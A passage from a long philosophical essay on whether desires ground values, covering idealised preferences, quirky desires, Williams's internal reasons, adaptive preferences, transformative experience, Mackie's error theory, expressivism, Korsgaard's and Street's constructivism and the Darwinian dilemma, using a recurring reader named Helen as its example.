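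This is a good reason to want Helen to have an accurate idea of each evening. It also helps with the detective novel, since she needs to know what reading it would be like, which doesn't obviously include the murderer's name. But the ice cream test works because the man's palate stays much the same from one flavour to the next. Helen's years in the studio and the monastery change how she reacts to things. She ends up with an accurate idea of an evening's reading whichever comes first, so Sobel's argument doesn't settle which of her reactions to trust. Enoch was not persuaded either, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

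Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel also discusses, counts only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and uses information to find the means to it. Lonnie wants to feel well, and drinking milk is a poor means to that. This simple view handles most of the examples that make improved desires attractive. But if Helen wants to watch television for its own sake, she may have no mistake about means to correct, and there may be nothing that makes her ranking of reading above television right.

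A theorist who wants more than this, and more than an accurate idea of the options, has to choose further conditions. Carlsmith asks why we should trust a person when she is calm rather than excited, or imagine her with more empathy than she has. If the theorist answers that calm people are better judges of what is worth wanting, he already has a standard of what is worth wanting that he didn't derive from calm people's desires. If he has no such answer, he could equally well have chosen excited people, and might have got a different ranking.

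### Letting Helen choose the conditions

He could let Helen choose. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams defended the use of information by arguing that every rational deliberator already has an interest in getting the facts right. Rosati later proposed using conditions that the person herself finds authoritative when she is sober and aware. Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished to be.

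Suppose Helen trusts what she thinks on a Saturday morning, when she has slept well and talked things over with a friend. She doesn't much trust what she thinks at ten at night with the remote control in her hand. Nobody else imposed these conditions on her, and they don't seem arbitrary to her. If we use them to define "suitably improved", reading ranks above watching television.

At nineteen, though, she trusted her first reactions and thought people who deliberated about their evenings were pretentious. Television ranked higher under the conditions she accepted then. So letting her choose the conditions has the same result as Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction, which is that she has replaced her standard since then rather than corrected it.

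It is also unclear why Helen's opinions about deliberation should overrule her other opinions. Carlsmith points out that both are just attitudes she happens to have, and that people do criticise their methods of reflection for leading to the wrong place. If reflecting on Saturday mornings began to convince Helen that her friends were a waste of time, she might conclude that there was something wrong with this way of reflecting. Like most people, she may also have no single view about how to deliberate, and her choice of method could depend on the weather or on what she had read that week.

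She could try to correct her choice of conditions by asking which ones she would choose under better conditions. But then she has to say which conditions are better, which is the question she started with. Looking for conditions that a person would still endorse after going through them doesn't help much, because someone who has been through a cult's training may sincerely recommend it. She could add more checks, but the series of checks has no natural end, just as the series of higher-order desires had none. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies to approve each step, and at once wonders why there aren't a hundred.

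In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by arguing that we can treat a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of what motivates her. A+ could then take Helen's ideals into account along with her cravings, and would have a reason to favour some of her reactions over others. But one of Helen's ideals is to be a reader. If A+ recommends reading because of that ideal, she is applying a standard Helen already had rather than building one from wants that were neutral about worth.

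This need not trouble a subjectivist much. He can say that Helen's ideals are themselves attitudes of hers, and that she corrects them piecemeal, using her views about deliberation to test her views about books and sometimes the other way round. She could learn a lot from imagining a better-informed self. But then the improved Helen's wants can't be what makes one thing better than another, because the actual Helen has to decide how far to trust them. Carlsmith describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and thinks the friend would be free to reject that self. Similarly, if Helen's improved self told her to give up reading, she could ask why, and the mere fact that her improved self wanted it would not be much of an answer.

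## Pointless wants, mistaken ends and learning to value something new

Helen could also ask whether wanting something herself gives her any reason to pursue it. Humeans usually think it does. *Desires, Motives, and Reasons* (Copp and Sobel, 2002) describes Humean subjectivism as the view that desires are the only source of reasons, so that someone who desires a thing has a reason, other things being equal, to do whatever would bring it about. A person who wants a glass of water on a hot day easily fits this view, but the example doesn't show that the desire supplies the reason, because there are other good reasons to drink the water. Philosophers have therefore invented examples of wants that seem to have nothing else in their favour.

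### Mud, grass and radios

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. If he doesn't want it for anything and can't say what is good about it, we don't understand him. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that a person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". She called a description that shows this good a *desirability characterisation*. Such a description can make a want understandable even if it is false. We can understand a man who wants the mud because he wrongly thinks it will cure his rheumatism, since health is a good. If he wants it because it is brown, he still needs to explain what is good about that.

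This sets a standard for wanting itself, though not a very demanding one. In *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, Bruckner (2016) recalls Anscombe's example of a Nazi, trapped and about to be killed, who wants to set up a mortar and kill some Jews nearby. The Nazi says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour that way. Anscombe thought this answer ended the question "What for?", and she chose a Nazi because almost everyone detests them. So we can see what a person finds good in something without thinking it good ourselves.

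In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines a grass counter, an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but enjoys only counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls had proposed that people generally enjoy activities more when they call on more complex skills, which would explain why they tend to prefer chess to draughts, and the grass counter is an exception. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation, such as neurosis, but that if this really was the man's unalterable nature, then counting grass was good for him. Bruckner points out that later critics of desire theories have used the example to support the opposite conclusion without discussing what Rawls said about it.

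The grass counter at least enjoys himself, but the American philosopher Warren Quinn described a case without the enjoyment. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote his 1993 description of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees to be off. The man doesn't do this to hear music or news, or even to hear sound. Smithies and Weiss add that this is not a reflex. He will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, and stay out if he thinks they are wired to explosives.

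Many philosophers define a desire as a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, and by that definition the man wants to turn on radios. Quinn concluded that his state may help to explain why he turns one on, but "does not make the act sensible". That seems right. The man's choices are consistent, but nothing counts in favor of any of them, which is a problem for anyone who follows Samuelson in defining preferences by choices and also thinks that preferences give reasons.

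### What the radio man lacks

Humeans can reply that this isn't an ordinary desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that the man has no desire to turn on radios, because he isn't disposed to feel attracted to doing it. If he thought about it, he would notice that he doesn't feel like listening, doesn't enjoy turning radios on and isn't helping anyone. The only reasonable conclusion would be that he has no reason to do it. They hold that someone has a reason to act only if it would be rational for her, on reflection, to believe that she has one.

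A man who felt drawn to turning on radios for its own sake would pass this test. Smithies and Weiss accept that, in Donald Davidson's example, someone with a yen to drink a can of paint has some reason to drink it, though he has a much stronger reason not to if he knows it will make him sick. Jonathan Dancy disagrees. He thinks that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly.

Quinn thought the radio man was missing something else, the thought that turning on radios leads to something good. T. M. Scanlon builds a similar element into desire. As Copp and Sobel explain his account, when Helen desires a drink, something about the drink seems to her to be a reason for having it. If ordinary desires are like this, Humeans can't both keep their reply about the radio man and explain reasons in terms of desires, because the desires they appeal to would already involve the idea of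 a reason. Copp and Sobel reject Scanlon's account of desire.

Smithies and Weiss avoid this difficulty by appealing to a feeling rather than a judgement. People can feel attracted to things they know to be worthless. Attraction also differs from compulsion, since someone with an irresistible urge to vomit doesn't find vomiting appealing. But Smithies and Weiss also say that feeling positively about an action gives a person reason to believe it has some value. If attraction matters because it is evidence of value, the value must come from something other than the attraction.

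To ground worth in attraction, a Humean has to say that attraction gives a reason even when it isn't evidence of anything. Perhaps an attraction to ice cream does give such a reason, but then the reason lasts only as long as the attraction. Helen thinks about flavours this way, but not about reading.

### In defence of quirky desires

Bruckner defends the theory that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, with one restriction. Satisfying a desire is good for her if and only if she could, when asked, describe its object in a way that lets other people see what she sees in it. Someone who watches the sunset because the colours are gorgeous meets this condition, but someone who can say only that she was brought up to watch it doesn't, because that explains where her habit came from, not what she likes about it.

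The grass counter may be able to explain his desire just as well as the first sunset watcher. He could say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that he enjoys noticing how each blade differs from the next. A man who wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt could say that he loves to hear them crash. The listeners don't have to share the desire. A heavy metal fan need only say "I like it", since everyone knows that people take pleasure in music, but someone who wants a pin has to say more. Bruckner doesn't think that idealised preferences would sort these cases any better, because people with quirky desires usually aren't missing any facts.

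One of the journal's referees objected that we may understand why somebody counts grass and still think it a waste of time. Bruckner answered that showing what one sees in an activity is the same as showing that it has a point, so an activity whose point is delight isn't pointless. This is persuasive about what is good for the grass counter. But Bruckner says his theory is not about moral or aesthetic value, or about what makes a life meaningful, so Helen can't use it to decide whether reading is more worthwhile than television when she can give an intelligible account of both.

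Bruckner's condition probably also depends on standards. According to him, a cult member who wants to drink poison because his leader said so fails the condition, since only other members would find that comprehensible. The Nazi with the mortar passes. Yet an outsider can understand wanting to obey a man one reveres at least as well as wanting to die as befits a Nazi. If the cult member fails because obedience is a bad reason for drinking poison, then Bruckner is judging the reason and not just asking whether people can understand it. He could let the cult member pass, but then he would have to say that drinking the poison was in some way good for this man.

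Eden Lin replied, in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* (2016), that a desire counts because the person is attracted to its object. This seems to better fit someone who loves walking on the beach but can't say why, or even recognise a reason when others suggest one. Bruckner has to say that the walks do her no good. *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons* (2018) defends Bruckner by arguing that Lin only reformulated his account, and that the two proposals pick out the same desires because of what it is to have a desire. If so, the beach walker doesn't really desire her walks, which is hard to believe when she clearly enjoys them.

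### Ends that nobody can fail to pursue

If some wants give reasons, they should be able to guide people, at least by requiring them to take the means to what they want. Most philosophers find this requirement uncontroversial. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) asks where it comes from and argues that empiricists in Hume's tradition can't explain how it guides anybody.

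A rule can guide Helen only if she could break it. Suppose she wants to finish a novel by Sunday, which means reading tonight, but she turns on the television. She seems to have failed to take the means to her end. But if her end is whatever she actually pursues, then tonight her end is watching television, and turning it on was the right means. If she had picked up the novel instead, reading it would have been her end, and she would again have taken the right means. On this view she can't go wrong, so her preference can't guide what she does.

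A Humean can avoid this by considering more than Helen's current action when identifying her ends. She bought the novel and turned down an invitation to read it. She will be annoyed with herself at midnight, and if a friend rang now to ask how the book was going, she would switch off the television. All this is true of her while she is watching, so she still has the end of finishing the novel but is failing to pursue it. Korsgaard's argument therefore works against a Humean who infers ends from each action alone, but I don't think it works against one who also considers this other evidence.

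Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume. He agrees that a norm must be possible to violate, but adds that it must also be something we could reasonably expect of people. He finds that no version of the general rule "take the means to your ends" meets both conditions. He concludes that there is no such rule, and that each desire for an end creates its own requirements. Helen ought to read tonight because she wants to finish the novel and can't finish it otherwise, not because a general rule about means also applies to her.

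Helen's wider dispositions make it possible for her to fail, but they don't show which of her choices is the failure. She watches television on seven evenings in ten, pays for two subscriptions and hurries home for the last episode of a series. By the same kind of evidence, television is also one of her ends, and she neglects it when she reads. The Humean might reply that she regrets watching but not reading. That identifies Helen's mistake, but by the same test a man who regrets every hour he spends with his children instead of at the office makes a mistake whenever he plays with them. His regret is one more disposition, and we may think the regret is mistaken.

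The dispositions also weaken over time. If Helen says every January that she wants to learn Italian, but opens the grammar only once a year, it becomes hard to say whether she keeps failing at this end or doesn't have it. A Humean can accept that there is no sharp line between the two. But the more often she neglects Italian, the less evidence there is that she has the end and is failing at it, so her behaviour can't show whether she ought to try harder or stop pretending.

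Korsgaard draws a much stronger conclusion, that nobody is required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, accepts the weaker and plausible claim that there is no requirement to take the means to ends one merely happens to desire. If Helen idly thinks it would be nice to own a boat, she isn't irrational if she doesn't save for one. But a burglar who is determined to rob a house and leaves his tools at home has bungled, even though nothing required him to rob anybody. Korsgaard needs to explain why that isn't the kind of failure she has in mind. She bases the requirement on the agent's autonomy, and therefore on what people do when they set themselves an end.

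### What a person could deliberate her way to

Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of how a person's reasons can depend on her motives even though she can be wrong about those reasons. In "Internal and External Reasons", first published in 1979, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach the motivation to do it by *sound deliberation* from motives she already has. On this account, a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a glass of petrol for gin wants to drink what is in the glass but has no reason to. Smithies and Weiss say instead that it is rational for him to drink it but inadvisable. The difference seems to be about the word "reason".

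For Williams, deliberation includes much more than finding means to an end. Helen might work out how to fit two plans into one weekend, decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or think about what would make an evening entertaining. She might also come to want something for the first time by imagining it vividly. Her existing motives can include loyalties, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation as well as ordinary wants, so they may already contain standards of worth.

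The account has an unwelcome consequence for the man who no longer cares about the drowning child. If sound deliberation from his motives wouldn't lead him to care, he has no reason to save the child. Williams allowed that we can still call such a man cruel or selfish, but he thought that if we said the man had a reason anyway, we would be saying something false about him.

Williams's account is harder to apply when a person's motives change while she thinks than when they stay much the same.

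### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after this story, and used it to criticise preference utilitarianism. He called a preference *adaptive* if it has shrunk to fit what the person can get, without her being aware of it.

Suppose Helen's grandmother had ten ambitions at eighteen. She fulfilled six, but the other four required a university education, and no university she could reach admitted women. By forty she had come to think that universities were for people who couldn't manage real work, and she had given up those four ambitions. The share of her wants that were satisfied had risen from 60 to 100 per cent. By this measure her life had improved a great deal, although only her wants had changed. A utilitarian could keep counting the four old ambitions, but would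 then also have to count every wish that people outgrow, such as a childhood wish to drive a train.

Elster didn't object to people deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. He also suggested a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience tends to keep her new preference when more options become available, while an adaptive preference tends to reverse. If a university began admitting women and the grandmother immediately wanted to go, her low opinion of universities had been adaptive, like the fox's opinion of the grapes.

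Williams's account deals well with many such cases. The grandmother may have false beliefs about what students do. Or she may still secretly read her brother's old textbooks, in which case deliberating from her present motives could lead her to apply. A Humean can then say that she has a reason to apply that she hasn't seen. He can also object to the university's policy on behalf of the women who never stopped wanting to go.

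But suppose the adaptation was complete, so that she has no false beliefs and no leftover curiosity, and wouldn't change her mind if she could go tomorrow. Then on Williams's account she has no reason to apply, and with a desire-based account we can say that her wants changed but not that the change was a loss. Compare a pianist who loses two fingers and gradually, without planning it, comes to care more about his garden. The process is the same as hers, and most people would admire him for it. We might say that somebody was to blame for her lack of options and nobody for his, but that shows that the university wronged her, not that she lost anything when she stopped wanting to go. To say she lost something, we have to think the education would have been worth having even if she didn't want it.

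### Choosing what you can't yet imagine

The grandmother never chose to change, but in *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discussed people who know that a choice will change them. People can normally decide between two outcomes by imagining each and asking how much they would like it. But nobody can know what durian tastes like before trying it, and some experiences also change what a person cares about. Paul's main example is having a first child. People may be unable to know what that is like until they do it, and it may also change what they care about.

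Suppose Helen is trying to decide whether to have a child. She gives a childless life seven out of ten and a life with a child three. Paul would say that the three is little more than a guess, since Helen doesn't know what she is scoring. But even if it accurately reflects her present preferences, they may change. If she became a mother, she might give life with her child nine and the childless life two, while if she stayed childless, her scores might stay the same. She would then be glad of her choice either way, and she couldn't use either set of preferences to determine which set should guide her decision.

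If Helen chose by how satisfied she would end up, she would prefer the nine to the seven. But by the same rule, she should take a pill that makes people so fond of counting grass that they give their new lives ten out of ten. If she refuses because she doesn't now want to be a grass counter, she is relying on her present preferences, and at present she doesn't want to be a mother either.

One reply to Paul is that Helen can ask other parents or read surveys of how they feel. Paul thinks that if Helen decided only on such evidence, she would leave out her own view of what her life should be like. Paul suggests that people facing these choices ask themselves whether they want to *discover* what the new life is like and who they would become. Helen can have that preference now, so a desire-based account can use it, but a sufficiently curious person could take the grass pill for the same reason.

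Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, but Paul's examples show how little it may achieve. Having a baby would probably give Helen new motives, but it isn't a way of deliberating about whether to have one. She may already have some reasons to have a baby, such as wanting a larger family around her when she is old. But the reasons she would give as a mother could be ones that no amount of thought would have led her to beforehand.

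Realists aren't obviously better placed to tell Helen what to do, because the standards they believe in may count both lives as worthwhile without ranking one above the other. But if counting grass is not worth a life, a realist can explain why she should refuse the pill. Someone who relies on desire can say only that Helen doesn't want to become like that, and that almost nobody does.

### The music student

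Paul's examples each involve a single decision, but people often work for years to change themselves. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to love classical music, which she doesn't yet much enjoy. A full appreciation of music can't be her motive, because she doesn't have one yet. But if she were there only for an easy grade, she wouldn't be trying to acquire one.

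Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, which stands in for a better reason she can't yet give. To keep going, she may depend on something she already wants, such as her teacher's good opinion, while recognising that this isn't really what music is for. If she found she could win the teacher's praise by pretending, she would feel she had missed what she came for.

Callard presents this as a difficulty for Williams. An obvious answer for him is that the student already wants to love music and could see by deliberating that the class will help. That explains why she enrols. It explains less well what she is doing in the third week, when she is listening to a string quartet for something she can't identify. If all she wanted was to love music, she should be happy to take a drug that made her enjoy anything with violins in it, but she would probably turn it down.

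A Humean could say that the student wants to hear whatever her teacher hears. People often want things under a description like this, as a patient may want whatever medicine the doctor thinks best. This explains much of what the student does. But two years later she may decide that her teacher overrates Brahms, and she will think of that as progress. She seems to have wanted to hear what was in the music, and to have used the teacher as a guide.

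She could still be wrong that there is anything there to value. A cult recruit may begin the same way, with a vague sense that the members understand something. He stays at first because they are kind to him, and after two years he says he used to be blind. Callard's description fits him as well as it fits the student, so we can't use it to tell which of them has learned something.

Helen also thinks she learned something after she was nineteen. Perhaps she used to find long novels dull because she skipped the dialogue and so missed most of the jokes, though she already liked jokes. If somebody had shown her what she was missing, she could have reached her present opinion from motives she already had, so Williams can say she had a reason to read the novels all along. But perhaps nothing she cared about at nineteen would have led her to them, however well she deliberated. Then Williams would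 have to say she had no reason to read them until she changed, whereas Callard could say she had one as soon as she began trying to see what was good about them, even if she couldn't yet say what it was.

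## Standards made by valuing

When Helen tries to see what is good about long novels, she assumes that there is something to see. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought this kind of assumption was false. In *Ethics* (1990, first published in 1977), he argued that there are no objective values, moral or aesthetic, and that people have to make their standards for themselves. Other philosophers agree that people make standards but deny that this makes thinking and talking about worth a mistake, or that anyone can make whatever standards she likes.

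### Mackie's two arguments

Mackie's first argument starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies and periods. Philosophy Level's *Mackie's Argument from Relativity* quotes his concession that this is "merely a truth of descriptive morality" and proves nothing by itself. Geologists disagree too, usually because their evidence is poor, but Mackie thought moral disagreement had a different explanation. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they grew up living monogamously, rather than having adopted it because they noticed it was right.

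One reply is that people share general principles and apply them in different circumstances. Two villages may agree that people should look after their old parents, though families in one do it at home and families in the other pay a nurse. Mackie accepted that this explains some disagreements, but he thought people often judge by an immediate reaction rather than by applying a principle. A better reply is that upbringing also explains why most people believe that the earth goes round the sun. They learned it at school, but it is still true, and somebody earlier had evidence for it. So Mackie also needs to show that nobody earlier had evidence about monogamy.

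His second argument, which he called the argument from queerness, is meant to show that. If reading were objectively better than television, that fact would demand something of Helen whatever she wanted, and knowing it would move her to act. By contrast, she can know the height of her bookcase and not care. Mackie found it hard to believe that the world contains facts with demands built into them. He also thought people could detect such facts only by some special faculty, quite unlike their ordinary ways of finding things out.

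A realist can give up the claim that knowing such a fact must move a person. The man on the beach may know that he ought to save the child and still not care. It remains odd that some facts count in favour of doing things, whatever anyone wants, but evidence seems odd in the same way. Fossils count in favour of believing in evolution, even for people who would rather not believe it. If nothing can count in favour of anything, nobody has a reason to accept Mackie's argument. A follower of Mackie could reply that fossils only make evolution likely, and that its being likely does not require anyone to believe it. He would then have to explain what is wrong with someone who agrees that evolution is very likely but declines to believe it.

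Mackie also explained why people think values are objective. Like Hume, he thought we read our feelings into the things that cause them. If a fungus disgusts us, we think of foulness as a quality of the fungus. *Patterns of objectification* suggests this explanation might support his view better than the two famous arguments do.

Philosophers usually call Mackie's position an *error theory*, because on this reading ordinary moral judgements presuppose an objectivity that nothing has. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the label and argues that he wasn't a moral nihilist of any kind. Mackie didn't want people to give up morality. He thought they needed it because their sympathies are limited and resources are scarce, so they have to work out rules that let them live together. One person can't change such rules alone, just as one driver in France can't change which side of the road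 people drive on. But this account gives Helen little help with her evenings, since her neighbours can live with her whether or not she reads.

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that the dispute was about anything. He imagined one world with objective values and another from which those values had disappeared. People in both would go on caring about the same things, so he couldn't see any difference between the two. Mackie answered that something "backs up and validates" part of people's concern only in the first world. Expressivists think that people's concern doesn't need such backing.

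### Wrong even if I stopped caring

The two best-known expressivists, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, have to explain how someone can think, "It would be wrong to leave the child to drown even if I stopped caring." If "wrong" meant "I am against it", this would be false, because someone who stopped caring would no longer be against it.

Expressivists answer that the speaker is expressing her opposition to leaving the child, not describing it. She imagines a beach where the child is drowning and she doesn't care, but she judges what happens there with the attitudes she has now. Her indifference is only part of the imagined scene. Blackburn's own example is kicking dogs. Someone who thought this would be all right if we all enjoyed it would be treating our enjoyment as what matters, when what matters is the dog's pain. Blackburn offers this as his own moral opinion.

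Gibbard gives plans the role that Blackburn gives to attitudes, an approach he continues in lectures on insight, consistency and "plans for living" (Gibbard 2007). For him, thinking that something is the thing to do in a situation is, roughly, planning to do it there. People can plan for situations they will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. They can also plan for having different desires, as when a smoker decides before a party to refuse the cigarette she will want there. Helen can therefore plan to read on her free evenings, including those when she has lost interest in reading.

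Peter Geach raised a difficulty for all such views. People often use words like "wrong" and "worthwhile" without judging anything to be wrong or worthwhile. For example, someone can accept "if the library is open, reading is the thing to do" without having a view about whether to read tonight. If she then learns that the library is open, she has to conclude that reading is the thing to do, and an expressivist should be able to explain why.

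Gibbard's explanation uses combinations of facts and plans. Suppose the library is either open or shut, and Helen can plan either to read or to watch television. That makes four combinations:

| | Plan to read | Plan to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Library open | Allowed | Ruled out by the conditional |
| Library shut | Allowed until she learns that it is open | Allowed until she learns that it is open |

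The conditional rules out one combination, and learning that the library is open rules out the bottom row. Only one combination remains, so Helen is committed to reading. This works well for the example, but it assumes that planning to do something and planning not to do it are inconsistent in the way two contradictory beliefs are. Philosophers still argue about whether expressivists can explain this inconsistency.

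The football supporter also has an attitude towards a time when she may have lost interest, but she doesn't think losing interest would be a fault. Blackburn can explain the difference by adding further attitudes. A person may be against an action, against people who do it, and against people who don't mind others doing it. If she is also against becoming such a person herself, she will regard losing her concern as a fault. The beach man has these further attitudes about drowning children, but not about vanilla. So expressivists can give the same results as Taylor's test.

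Taylor also wanted the test to show that a person who judges something worthwhile assumes there is a standard by which her judgement could be wrong. Blackburn can accommodate much of this too. On his view, when Helen wonders whether she is wrong about reading, she is wondering whether she would still rank it so highly if she improved, by her own idea of improvement.

But in 2007 Andy Egan pointed out an awkward consequence of Blackburn's account. Suppose Helen's view of reading would survive every change she would count as an improvement. She then can't make sense of the idea that it is mistaken. The snob's view of coats might also survive every change he would count as an improvement, yet she can easily think that he is mistaken. So she has to regard herself as safe from a kind of error that he can make, and he has to think the same about himself. Most people who are modest about their standards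 think that they could be wrong in this way too. Expressivism therefore seems to explain the judgement that reading would be better even if Helen stopped caring, but not fully her sense that even a standard that would survive all those changes might be wrong. Taylor can't use that sense to refute Mackie, though, because Mackie agreed that people have it and thought it was an illusion.

A simpler way to make standards hold when people stop caring is to use "good" as a name for whatever fits the attitudes we actually have now. Rescuing children would then be good even in a world where nobody cared about them. But Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that people in that world could do the same with their own attitudes. Each side would then use "good" correctly in its own sense, and neither would contradict the other. Expressivists avoid this problem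 because people who plan to rescue a child and people who plan to walk on disagree about what to do, however they define their words.

### What valuing might commit a person to

Constructivists try to show that valuing itself sets standards we can get right or wrong. Korsgaard (1992) makes the most ambitious attempt in *The Sources of Normativity*, arguing that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in themselves and in everyone else.

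Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Helen wants to turn on the television and asks herself whether wanting to is a reason to do it. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, such as a reader, a daughter or someone who keeps her word. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*, the descriptions under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living.

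Helen could give up most of her practical identities, but Korsgaard, like Taylor, thinks she couldn't give up all of them. Korsgaard's explanation is that Helen is a reflective creature who can't act without reasons. Following Kant, she calls this feature humanity. If Helen treats being a daughter as a source of reasons, she is relying on her humanity to give that identity its authority, so she must value her humanity, whether or not she has noticed.

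The last step is from Helen's humanity to other people's. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" He can't hear this as mere noise. He knows that he would object, and that his objection would give his tormentor a reason to stop. According to Korsgaard, he must then admit that the stranger's objection gives him a reason to stop.

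If this argument succeeded, it would establish a standard that binds the snob and the duellist as well as Helen, without assuming that any value exists apart from valuing. But two of the steps seem doubtful. We don't always value what we need in order to value other things. A man who regrets ever coming to care about anything needs the capacity to care in order to feel that regret, but he may still wish he didn't have it. Korsgaard can reply that his capacity for reflection is the source of his reasons' authority as well as a condition of his having them. But he may think that their authority, if they have any, comes from what he cares about.

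The step to other people is harder still. The tormentor can understand that the stranger has a reason to want him to stop, just as a chess player can understand that her opponent has a reason to attack her queen without concluding that she has a reason to help. He may think that each person's humanity is the source of that person's own reasons.

In 2006 David Enoch raised a different objection to every theory that derives standards from what it is to be an agent. Even if Korsgaard is right that agents are committed to valuing humanity, someone might ask why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does nearly everything agents do but lacks this commitment. Korsgaard's defenders reply that by asking for a reason he is already acting as an agent. But even if he can't avoid being an agent, he may have no reason to care about meeting the standards of agency, just as a person who can't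 leave a game may have no reason to care whether he plays it properly.

### A perfectly coherent Caligula

In *Morality as consistency in living*, Gibbard (1999) responds to Korsgaard's lectures by testing her view with an idealised version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula values torturing people for fun. He knows all the facts, reasons flawlessly and has coherent values. If Korsgaard is right, he must have made a mistake, because he values something without valuing humanity. Sharon Street thinks he need not have made any mistake.

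Walden describes Street as a constructivist in Hume's tradition who denies that valuing as such commits anyone to much. On Street's view, a person's reasons to act depend on the particular values she happens to start with. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) argues that constructivism is best understood by its appeal to the practical standpoint of someone who holds values, rather than to a procedure.

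A person can still be wrong on this view. Suppose a man thinks he may treat outsiders worse than his own people. If that judgement conflicts with most of his other judgements about how to treat people, and he would give it up after weighing them all, it is mistaken now, even if he never does the weighing. Philosophers call the result of such weighing *reflective equilibrium*. So Street, like Williams, can say that at nineteen Helen was already wrong about reading, provided she could have corrected her opinion by reasoning from what she valued then.

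Street therefore avoids a difficulty for theories of idealised preference, which had to choose conditions for improving Helen from outside. But Street's view may not give a single answer either. If Helen thinks that evenings are for rest and that time is for learning, she could reach equilibrium by giving up either judgement.

Caligula still values cruelty after reaching equilibrium. Street accepts that he therefore has reason to torture people, and in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) she tries to make this conclusion easier to believe. She thinks people picture him too much like a real tyrant. Real cruel people have friends, resent being treated unfairly and want others to respect them, so their cruelty probably conflicts with much else that they value. A coherent Caligula could have no such conflict, so he would have to be more like a visitor from another planet.

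The paper takes its title from Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. This looks less plainly irrational once we ask what happens on the Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which criticises Street's paper, reports her point that if his preferences changed at midnight, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. If the earlier self had booked a painful operation for Tuesday, he would have to plot against the later self to make him undergo it. His choice then seems less like one person's error than like an enemy's plan. Street thinks a fuller description of Caligula should weaken our confidence in the same way.

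Her main reason is that values come only from the standpoints of creatures who value things. If nothing in Caligula's own standpoint counts against him, we would need a standard independent of every standpoint to say that he is mistaken, and she thinks there is none. She adds that nobody has to put up with him. His victims and the rest of us have excellent reasons to resist him because of what we value.

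This is consistent, and it may be enough for deciding what to do about Caligula, since we can still call him cruel and lock him up. But we can't say that he is missing anything, and people partly meant that the beach man was missing something when they said the child was worth saving whether or not he cared. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure defends a version of Street's view that gives shared history a larger role. This explains why we are unlikely to meet a Caligula, but not what would be wrong with his reasoning if we did.

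### The Darwinian dilemma

Realists say that Caligula is missing something. Street's 2006 argument is that if they were right, we would have no good reason to think that we weren't missing it too:

1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on what people value.
2. Realists hold that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes.
3. Either natural selection's influence is related to those truths or it isn't.
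4. If it isn't, most of our judgements about value are probably wrong, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If it is, natural selection must have favoured our ancestors for recognising those truths, but biologists can explain our judgements better without them.

Street concludes that realists have to accept either an implausible scepticism or a poor scientific explanation, and that we should reject realism.

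To support the first premise, Street asks us to imagine creatures who took a danger to their lives as a reason to approach it. They would run off cliffs and leave few descendants. Nearly everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food. Street thinks natural selection shaped unreflective tendencies, which later influenced people's considered judgements. She doesn't claim that people inherit finished moral opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called upon to kill other males' young, and our moral codes would probably be different. She admits that the details are speculative.

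Street illustrates the fourth premise with a boat bound for Bermuda and steered only by wind and tide. It might get there, but nobody should expect it to. Someone might object that people can steer by reflecting on their values. Street answers that people can assess a value only by relying on their other values, and if natural selection pushed all of them off course, reflection will not correct them.

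The fifth premise rests on a comparison between two evolutionary explanations. A biologist explaining why creatures who noticed fires did well has to mention fires, because fires burn things. But to explain why parents who thought they should look after their children did well, she needs to say only that they looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not their opinion was true. The same approach explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse, which is hard to explain as the recognition of a truth, since many people now think it wrong. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that natural selection favoured people who got moral truths right, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

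Natural selection could not have shaped preferences between novels and television. But Street says any other cause could take its place, provided that the cause had extensive influence and that the best explanation of it didn't mention independent truths. Helen's mother, who read every night, might be such a cause.

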